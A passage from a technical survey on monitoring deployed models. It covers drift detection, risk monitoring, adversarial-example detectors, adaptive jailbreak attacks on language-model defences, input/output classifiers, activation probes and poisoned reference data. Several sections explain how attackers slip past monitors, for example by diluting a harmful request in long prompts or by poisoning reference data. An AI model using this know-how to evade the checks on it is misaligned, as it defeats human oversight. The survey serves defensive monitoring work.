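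D3M was less dependable on heart-disease records. With 50 patients, it detected 69% of batches on average, but the rate varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 33 points). A classifier trained to tell old records from new ones detected 98%. Detectron, an older disagreement method, also did better than D3M in several of these comparisons, but it needs the training data and has to train models during monitoring.

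### What a few labels add

An operator can estimate the error rate from a small random sample of labelled live data, without assuming anything about the type of shift. The estimate is imprecise, but the operator can improve it by combining these labels with predicted labels for the unlabelled data, a method called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an operator has labels for 200 recent messages but not for 3,000 others, and uses a second model to guess the missing labels. Judged by these guesses, the filter is wrong about 8% of the unlabelled messages. On the labelled messages, the guesses imply an error rate of 9%, but the true rate is 13%. The guesses therefore understate the error rate by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is

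$$8\% + (13\% - 9\%) = 12\%.$$

The labelled sample alone would have given 13%. The combined estimate is lower because the guesses suggest that the labelled messages were slightly harder than the rest.

The correction removes the bias no matter how bad the second model is, but better guesses make the estimate more precise. Suppose that for 12 of the 200 messages, the guesses and the true labels disagree about whether the filter was right. In ten of these, the guesses miss a real error, and in the other two they indicate an error where there was none. The combined estimate then has a typical error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the labelled sample alone. The operator would need about 160 more labels to get the same precision without the guesses.

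Poor guesses can add more noise than they remove, so an operator can give them a weight $\eta$:

$$\hat R = \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{unlabelled}} + \big(\hat R_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

Here $\tilde R$ is an error rate measured against the guesses, and $\hat R_{\text{labelled}}$ is the true error rate on the labelled sample. The formula reduces to the calculation above when $\eta = 1$ and does not use the guesses when $\eta = 0$.

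The labelled messages must be a fair sample of the live ones. If they are the messages that users complained about, the true error rate on them will be unusually high and the correction will be wrong. A lender has a harder version of this problem because it can observe repayment only on the loans it approved.

### Monitoring risk over time

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use these estimates in a monitor that runs continuously. At each step it receives a few labelled inputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones, and it estimates the average risk since monitoring began:

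$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} R_{t'}.$$

The monitor calculates a lower confidence limit $L_t$ for this average and an upper limit $U_0$ for the risk under normal conditions. It raises an alarm when $L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$.

The limits account for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, which the operator chooses. An alarm is false if the average risk has never exceeded the tolerance. The guarantee therefore covers harmless drift as well as no drift, which the input tests in the previous section could not offer. Zhang and colleagues call it assumption-free. It holds for any sequence of shifts and any second model, but it requires the labelled inputs at each step to be random draws from the live distribution.

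In the experiments, the new monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The first experiment added gradually increasing noise to the images a classifier had to recognize, and the average risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels did not raise an alarm during the experiment.

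In another experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The average risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with guessed answers and 530 without them. Better guesses led to earlier alarms. Across five models used to guess the answers, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 with a small open model to step 450 with GPT-4.1.

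The guesses saved some time, but most of the delay remained. These results are for a monitor with up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over its lifetime. Many operators would find that too high, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further.

Averaging errors since launch also makes the monitor slow to notice late changes. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 days and then 15%, and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points. The average doesn't pass 10% for another 1,000 days, even if the operator knows of every error. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to detect persistent deterioration. Restarting the average periodically would help but would weaken the guarantee, as it does for the betting monitor described earlier.

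### Population changes and pipeline faults

A drop in recorded activity may mean that customers have changed, or that the software recording their activity has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an operator has to separate these causes to estimate the harm. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. If people really listen less, more of them will leave. But if the software that prepares the model's inputs fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros, those users are as likely to stay as before.

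Two standard ways of estimating performance each suit one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to past users with low activity, which is right if people are listening less. If the zeros come from a fault, however, it wrongly treats active listeners like past users who had stopped listening. Optimal transport suits the fault but not a real change in behaviour, because it assumes that only the recorded values have changed. It matches live users to past users and copies the past users' outcomes.

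Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departures it predicts with the share of its predicted departures that happen. The table gives the average error of these estimates.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
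| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, an operator would have done better to assume that performance hadn't changed than to use either method.

Their own approach recreates the live conditions on old data with known outcomes. Suppose the pipeline's records show that 60% of live users have no recorded age and that the pipeline substitutes a default. The operator deletes ages from the old data at the same rate and fills in the same default, then reweights the old users so that features untouched by the fault, such as country and listening activity, match the live population. Running the model on this adjusted data estimates its current performance. Repeating the test with one fault removed estimates how much fixing that fault would improve performance.

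This usually gave better estimates. Across twelve benchmark datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in F1 was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing values, though, assuming no change was slightly better, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.4.

A simulated twelve-week run of the streaming model shows how this could help an operator decide what to repair, because the size of a data fault was a poor guide to the value of fixing it. In week 6, user-profile lookups failed for a substantial share of users, but fixing them would have helped little. Correcting a faulty table of payment types would have helped the most. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date summary of listening activity would have made F1 slightly worse.

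The approach works only if the pipeline's records reveal the important faults and users who are alike on the unaffected features behave as they did before. In week 8 it missed a sharp fall in performance that the simulated faults had not caused. The share of users leaving had nearly doubled since the previous week, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. In the main experiments, they also gave the method correct information about the faults, so it may do worse in a real pipeline, where someone has to find the faults first.

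### Evidence from hospitals

Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested several drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. The images drifted, but the diagnostic model's measured performance was a poor indicator of that drift. Whether the detectors detected it depended heavily on the number of images and the patients they came from.

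Drift can be harmful even when it doesn't change the measured error rate, because that rate covers only the diagnoses that the labels record. If a model and its labels have no category for a new disease, the error rate can stay the same while the model fails to identify patients who have it. A drift alarm is still useful then, because it gives someone a reason to look at the images and ask whether the labels are still adequate.

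More recently, Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records from general internal medicine wards. They used data from before 2018 to train a model to predict death within 14 days, then tracked it in half-year periods. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods they tested.

A monitor that almost never raised an alarm would also have passed that test, so Nguyen and colleagues created a harmful shift as well. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more patients of other ages. The model's performance fell substantially. All of the methods detected the shift, and D3M did about as well as the best of the others, so its advantage was in avoiding false alarms when the drift was harmless. However, the harmful shift was artificial and large. A hospital would need to test D3M on smaller and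 more gradual declines before taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that its model was still performing well.

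## Why drift monitors miss adversarial inputs, and what is monitored instead

The drift monitors described so far mostly average over many inputs. This helps them detect changes like an ageing population or a broken data pipeline, which affect many inputs at once. An attacker can avoid detection by sending too few inputs to move the average, or by choosing inputs that look normal on whatever the monitor measures.

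### Ten attacks in a million messages

Suppose a mail service handles a million messages a day, 10.5% of them containing "prize", and ten are attacks. Even if all ten contain the word and replace messages that don't, the share rises by only 0.001 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the daily share by 0.03 points, about thirty times as much.

In general, $k$ attacks among $n$ inputs move any share by at most $k/n$, while the typical random error in a share $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The attacks therefore stand out only if $k$ is well above $\sqrt{p(1-p)\,n}$, about 300 here. At a service with a hundred times the traffic, ten times as many attacks a day could go unnoticed.

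A monitor could look for extreme values instead of averages, but this works only if an attack is extreme on a feature the monitor measures. Spam padded with "meeting" and "agenda", for example, has an ordinary length and ordinary words.

Some tests have missed attacks even when every input was adversarial. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, altered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images so that a classifier would get them wrong. Maximum mean discrepancy, the test that compares whole inputs by similarity, found no significant difference between the altered images and natural ones, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

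Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that this failure came largely from the choice of similarity function. They replaced the standard function with one based on features from deep inside the classifier, which differ greatly between altered and natural images. They tuned this function on part of the batch under test. They also changed how the test computes its p-value, because altered images may not be independent if several come from the same original. On batches of 500 images, the new test detected attacks more often than the existing tests they compared it with.

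When attackers also tried to evade a simplified version of the test, the full test still detected them, and the share of their images that fooled the classifier fell from 100% to 61%. So a test can distinguish a group of adversarial images from natural ones. But if ten inputs in a million are attacks, a random batch of 500 has a 99.5% chance of containing none.

### Detectors for single inputs

A detector that judges each input separately avoids the averaging problem. Carlini and Wagner tested nine such detectors, all for images, along with the batch test described above, and defeated all ten. Six of the ten were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present.

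The researchers then tried adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Such an attacker can treat the detector as one more part of the model to fool. If $g(x)$ is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker looks for a permitted change that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \big[\ell(f(x+\delta), y) - c\, g(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $c$ sets how much weight to give to avoiding suspicion. Against these attacks, five of the ten detectors added no protection. Three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

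A detector by Metzen and colleagues used the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. It detected 99% of simple attacks. On stronger attacks, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected only 81%, and it also flagged 28% of natural images. An adaptive attack evaded the detector completely.

Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, worked on handwritten digits because the border pixels in the dataset's unmodified images are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks changed them. An attacker who leaves the border alone removes this clue, and CIFAR-10 images don't have it.

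A third detector, by Feinman and colleagues, flagged images whose features were unlike those of the training data. But on CIFAR-10, it scored the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time. This is a serious problem for out-of-distribution detection as a defence, because an adversarial input need not be unusual by the measure the detector uses.

### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

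Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the correct answer.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts and correctly classifies $x$ itself, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

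1. Run the detector on the input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts it, give the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search the inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and give the answer for that one.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The original $x$ is within the search area and the detector accepts it, so there is at least one input for the search to find. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The detector gives no wrong answers at that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct. If the detector fails on a fraction $\beta$ of images at distance $\varepsilon$, the new classifier fails on at most a fraction $\beta$ of them at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

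The proof requires a measure of distance in which going from $x$ to a third point through $\hat x$ is never shorter than going directly. The usual measures of change to an image satisfy this, but the size of a sticker or patch does not. The detector must also accept clean images, which rules out the trivial defence of rejecting everything.

The resulting classifier may be far too slow to run. For every rejected input, it has to search a huge space in which small changes can switch the detector between accepting and rejecting. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, trying only the largest permitted increase and decrease of each pixel would mean checking $2^{784}$ images. Faster search methods exist, but they may miss the inputs the detector accepts.

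The theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors. Tramèr argues that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. A detector should therefore be treated with suspicion if it implies an extraordinarily robust classifier, even a slow one.

He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. On CIFAR-10, for example, Raghuram and colleagues claimed at least 56% robust accuracy for their detector at a distance of 4. That implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. On handwritten digits, they claimed the same detector could withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed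 to make changes that large could often turn one digit into another.

The claims could still be true, since someone might find a way to turn extra computing power into robustness. But Tramèr's explanation, that most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, is more likely. The theorem also holds in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a slow detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. Allowing a model to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the size of the changes it can withstand, which is helpful but much less than many developers claimed for their detectors.

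### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

The theorem barely applies to attacks on language models, because an attacker who writes a whole message isn't confined to a small distance from some original. The evidence on these attacks comes from experiments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

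Four of the defences were separate filter models that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Over 500 people also attempted attacks in a competition. On a subset of the tasks, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every task.

These success rates don't predict how often ordinary attackers succeed, because Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken at all. They still consider filters worth having, since filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that a low success rate against a fixed list of old attacks is almost no evidence of security.

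### Most alarms are false

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade has trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of alarms that are real is

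$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

Checking every alarm would take 336 hours at two minutes each. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless requests.

A second check on the flagged requests is more practical. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests would remain, so 47% of the final alarms would be real. In practice, two detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a second check helps most when it relies on different evidence from the first.

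### Watching sequences of queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model often has to query it many times to build an adversarial input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this series of queries rather than the finished adversarial input. Each query tends to be a slightly altered version of an earlier one, and ordinary users rarely send long runs of nearly identical images.

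One monitor stores each account's recent images as short lists of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. For every new query, it calculates the average distance to the most similar stored queries. If the distance is too small, the service can close the account. Closing accounts makes an attack more expensive when each new account requires, for example, a valid credit card or phone number. Monitors that check inputs one at a time may miss such an attack because, as *AdvQDet* (2024) notes, most were not designed to recognize the intermediate queries an attacker sends while searching for an input that works.

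Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. Real users may be harder to distinguish from attackers, since someone might upload twenty photos of the same dog. The researchers acknowledged that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

*Blacklight* (2020) reports that the 2019 monitor caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight's method cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%. But no monitor of this kind can detect an attack that someone prepares offline on a substitute model and sends once.

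### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Operators of language models can also check the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for the model's answers. Developers write rules about which content to allow and use them to generate training examples for both classifiers. Checking answers as well as prompts helps when someone uses a new jailbreak to extract a familiar kind of harmful information.

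In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic report that attackers could get past this system partly because the second classifier read each answer without its prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and answer together. This made the system harder to break but increased its compute use by 50%. To reduce compute use, they added a lighter first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

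They paid people to attack each version and try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Live queries flagged | Computing cost, relative to the first |
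|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but it is less certain that it is more secure. If it were as easy to break as the first system, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one serious break about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage version, this would happen about half the time. The protected models also changed between versions, as did some of the questions and payments.

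Nobody in the programme found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in that much detail. Nobody in the programme found such an attack on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final system's first stage sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, a fifth of the flagged queries would be attacks. Anthropic doesn't report the share of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the flagged queries were harmless.

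Query monitoring could make such a system more useful. The one serious break took about 30 hours to find, and monitoring might flag a real attacker's account because of the failed attempts made over that time. Monitoring would not help once the attacker had shared a working prompt, because the next person could use it straight away.

### Probes that read a model's activations

The cheap first stage in Anthropic's final system is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In the simplest version, if $\phi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

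$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \phi_t + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, as one would expect if they rely partly on different evidence.

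Probes can also fail under distribution shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, but also tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares a simple probe, the design they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model asked to classify the same prompts.

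| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Long attacks missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Newly disguised attacks missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts for the same reason that drift monitors miss rare attacks. It averages its score over all tokens, so a 100-token request among 900,000 tokens makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. The selected probe instead averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest result. This brings back the problem of repeated testing, because the probe has hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm on a long prompt. One variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of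 harmless long prompts.

The results support the claim that probes weaken on inputs unlike their training data, but the problem depends on the probe's design and isn't unique to probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost. The selected probe handles long prompts because its developers knew about them in advance, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a shift nobody anticipated. The long prompts were also artificial, made by combining requests with public code.

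The 42% figure probably understates the danger from a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues call that test "adaptive red teaming", but a language model disguised each attack in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. They say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The probe also raises too many false alarms to work alone. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of its alarms on short prompts would be real. Google DeepMind therefore also tested it as a first stage, with Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding the uncertain cases. This combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

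### Backdoors and poisoned reference data

While a backdoor's trigger is absent, the model receives normal inputs and gives normal answers, so a monitor of live traffic has nothing to detect. When the trigger appears, an output classifier might flag a harmful answer, and a detector that checks individual inputs might flag a strange trigger. Neither would help much if the trigger were an ordinary file path and the output looked like an ordinary command.

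An attacker who can alter the reference data can make a monitor treat attacks as normal. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reference messages (2%) contain a spammer's made-up word. If 2% of live messages also contain it, a drift test finds no difference. If the spammer later stops, the share falls to zero and the monitor raises an alarm even though the attack has ended.

Poisoned reference data can also ruin the threshold of a detector for single inputs. Suppose the operator sets the threshold to flag any message stranger than 99% of the reference messages, and the 200 planted messages are stranger than all the others. The strangest 1%, which is 100 messages, are then all planted, so the threshold falls in the middle of the planted messages. About half of the spammer's later messages pass, and the detector stops flagging ordinary mail. An operator who sees fewer false alarms might think the detector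 has improved.

Screening data before use doesn't reliably keep out poisoned records. Hu and colleagues studied robots that update their model of the world. They kept the poisoned records close to clean ones, and the attack got past several screening methods, including one based on cumulative sums. The attack targeted training data, but an operator might well use the same records as a drift monitor's reference data.

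The table summarizes these cases. The entries on backdoors and poisoned reference data are inferences from what each monitor measures, not results of direct tests. For classifiers and probes, "reference data" means the examples that developers used to train them and set their thresholds.

| Monitor | Accidental drift | Adversarial inputs | Dormant backdoor | Backdoor after its trigger appears | Effect of poisoned reference data |
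|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift test on batches of inputs | Yes, if a measured feature changes enough | Only if they are numerous and differ on a measured feature | No | Only if the trigger becomes common | The planted pattern counts as normal |
| Out-of-distribution score for each input | Sometimes | Only if they look unusual | No | Only if the trigger looks unusual | Inputs like the planted ones pass |
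| Error rate on a random labelled sample | Yes, if it raises the error rate enough | Rarely, because the sample seldom contains one | No | Rarely, for the same reason | An inflated normal error rate hides later errors |
| Query-sequence monitor | No | Yes, if the attacker sends many similar queries | No | No, if the attacker already knows the trigger | Runs of similar queries count as normal |
| Input and output classifiers | Only indirectly, if the share of flagged traffic changes | Often, but much less against adaptive attacks | No | If the output is of a kind they recognize as harmful | Planted content passes |
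| Activation probe | Only indirectly, if the share of flagged traffic changes | Often, but much less against adaptive attacks | No | Possibly, if the activations resemble those of known attacks | Planted content passes |

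## Baselines, responses and legal duties in operational monitoring

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the operator has already decided what counts as normal, how much deterioration to accept and how to respond if it exceeds that limit. A sensible baseline is the model's error rate on a random labelled sample from its first weeks in use, because the test data may not have been representative of actual users. This baseline should stay fixed. If the error rate rises by half a point every month and the operator tolerates a rise of 2 points, comparison with the fixed baseline triggers an alarm in the fifth month. An operator who compares each month only with the previous one never gets an alarm, even though the error rate is 12 points higher after two years.

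The operator also needs to log each case's input and output, the version of the model and of the software around it, and the correct answer if it arrives later. Without version numbers, nobody can tell whether a change in the outputs began with a software release. Recording the reasons for the alarm settings also helps. According to the survey by Leest and colleagues, engineers typically rely on their own judgement for rules such as raising an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and often write these rules down only in chat messages or personal notes.

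### Following one alarm

Suppose the monitor on the spam filter shows that 19.5% of messages now contain "prize", up from 10.5%. The easiest explanation to check is a fault in the data pipeline, such as a mail loop delivering the same message many times. It would suggest a fault if the jump came at the exact time of a software release, or if the filter processed a different number of messages than the mail server received.

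Leest and colleagues describe a similar alarm at an online shop, whose records show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. If the cause is an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model may need retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, someone has to repair the pipeline. To tell these cases apart, the engineer has to consult error logs, the marketing calendar and news from outside the company.

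If the spam filter's pipeline is sound, the operator can label a random sample of recent messages, including ones the filter discarded. At the old error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 400 would usually contain no errors. Suppose the sample contains 12 errors, all legitimate messages about the raffle. The estimated error rate is then 3%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 5%. A second sample, drawn only from messages containing the word "prize", would help explain the errors but not estimate the overall rate.

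At 10,000 messages a day, an error rate of 3% means about 300 lost honest messages. The operator could stop this immediately by delivering every message that contains "prize". That would let through about 900 spam messages a day, tripling the error rate. But if losing an honest message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam message, the daily harm would fall from the equivalent of 3,000 spam messages to 900. The operator should therefore judge a response by how much it reduces harm, because harm can fall even when the error rate rises.

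### Choosing a repair

Delivering every "prize" message is a cruder but safer fallback while the operator looks for a lasting repair, which depends on what changed. Other fallbacks are to send uncertain cases to a person or to let the model decline to answer.

| Response | What it can repair | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline repair | Corrupted or missing inputs | The world has really changed |
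| Fallback | Nothing permanently, but it limits the harm from any cause | Too many cases for the people or rules that take over |
| Recalibration | Label shift | The model can no longer tell the classes apart |
| Retraining | Covariate or concept shift, given correct labels from the new conditions | The change is temporary, or the new labels are wrong |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A harmful change to the model or the software around it | The earlier version handles the new inputs no better |
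| Withdrawal | Nothing, but it stops the harm when no fallback is good enough | Users need the service and have no alternative |

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities or its alarm threshold and leaves the rest of the model alone. Under label shift, the correction for a yes-or-no prediction is exact:

$$\frac{Q(Y=1\mid x)}{Q(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} \times \frac{Q(Y=1)/Q(Y=0)}{P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)}.$$

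Suppose a model trained on a population where 10% of people were ill gives a patient a 50% probability of illness. At a clinic where 1% are ill, the odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. But a new threshold can't help a spam filter that looks only for the word "prize" tell raffle mail from prize spam, because the filter gives both the same score.

Retraining can help with the raffle mail if the new data contain labelled raffle messages and the filter's inputs include the words that set them apart. The operator must also decide how much old data to keep. Old data usually help after a covariate shift, but after a concept shift they make the new relationship harder to learn. In the crude filter's mail, the share of "prize" messages that are spam has fallen from 95% to 46%. If the operator adds one week of new mail to nine weeks of old, the share in the combined data is still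 87%, and the retrained filter continues to discard every "prize" message.

### When retraining makes matters worse

Retraining a model on faulty inputs builds the fault into its predictions. In the music-streaming example, a model retrained on records with false zeros learns that customers with no activity often stay. Once an engineer fixes the bug, the model underestimates the risk of losing customers who really have stopped listening.

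Retraining on a temporary change causes similar trouble. If the operator retrains the filter on a month of raffle mail and the raffle then ends, the filter will let through too much spam containing "prize". Using the fallback during the raffle would have been enough. Retraining can also add poisoned data, as with the spammer whose delivered messages counted as honest mail.

Labels are most misleading when people act on the model's predictions and so change the outcomes that become labels. Suppose that out of 100 hospital patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, 60 would deteriorate without early treatment. The model raises an alarm for all of them, doctors treat them, and only 30 deteriorate. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk at 30%. If the hospital's alarm threshold is 40%, the next 100 such patients get no alarm, and 60 of them may deteriorate. To avoid this, the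 hospital has to record which patients received treatment because of an alarm and account for this when retraining the model.

The operator should therefore test a retrained model against the one it replaces, on the same recent cases. Suppose the old filter makes 30 errors on 1,000 labelled messages and the new one makes 18. The comparison depends on the messages that only one filter gets wrong. If the old filter alone is wrong on 16 messages and the new one alone on 4, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time if the filters were equally accurate. The operator should also run the new filter on older mail, in case retraining has made it less accurate there, and give it a small share of the traffic before the rest. Keeping the old version allows a rollback if the new one performs badly.

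### When somebody else can change the model

So far the model has stayed the same until its operator changed it. Many companies instead rent a language model from a provider and reach it through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. Their users find new uses for it, their own developers rewrite the prompts and add tools, and the provider may update the model. Let $f_0$ be the whole system at launch, including its prompts and tools, and $f_1$ the system today. If the distribution of requests has changed from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$, the change in risk is

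$$R_{Q_1}(f_1) - R_{Q_0}(f_0) = \big[R_{Q_1}(f_1) - R_{Q_1}(f_0)\big] + \big[R_{Q_1}(f_0) - R_{Q_0}(f_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the system, and the second is the effect of the shift in requests. To separate them, the operator would have to run the old system on today's requests, which is impossible once the provider has retired the old model. As a partial substitute, the operator can save a fixed set of prompts with the old system's answers and regularly send the same prompts to the current system. If the new answers are worse, a shift in requests can't be the reason. But the saved prompts gradually stop resembling what people ask.

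The loss is also harder to define. A spam filter's classification is right or wrong, but a summary can be accurate but too long, or readable but slightly misleading. Operators have to combine partial measures, such as whether generated code passes its tests, how human reviewers rate a sample of answers, and how another language model rates the rest. That model's ratings need their own baseline, since the rating model may change too.

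### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about 4, although the prompt asked it to think step by step.

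Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model may keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. Providers regularly train models further after the initial, expensive phase, and this easily changes their behaviour. The critics also found flaws in the first version of the study. All 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The study had also marked code as a failure if the model added any explanatory text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

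The figures above come from a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites, so addressing that objection did not remove the drop. But more than half of the composites in the range it used are even, and the March version of GPT-4 could spot those easily. The critics had left out numbers with small factors. The revised study also contains good evidence for the critics' main point. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, so most of the drop came from that instruction no longer working. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

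The criticism corrects the headline, but as the essay acknowledges, that does little to help a company whose product relied on the old prompt. OpenAI let customers choose a dated version, which delays such problems, but at the time it kept each version available for only a few months. Undated names refer to whatever version is current. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one undated name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

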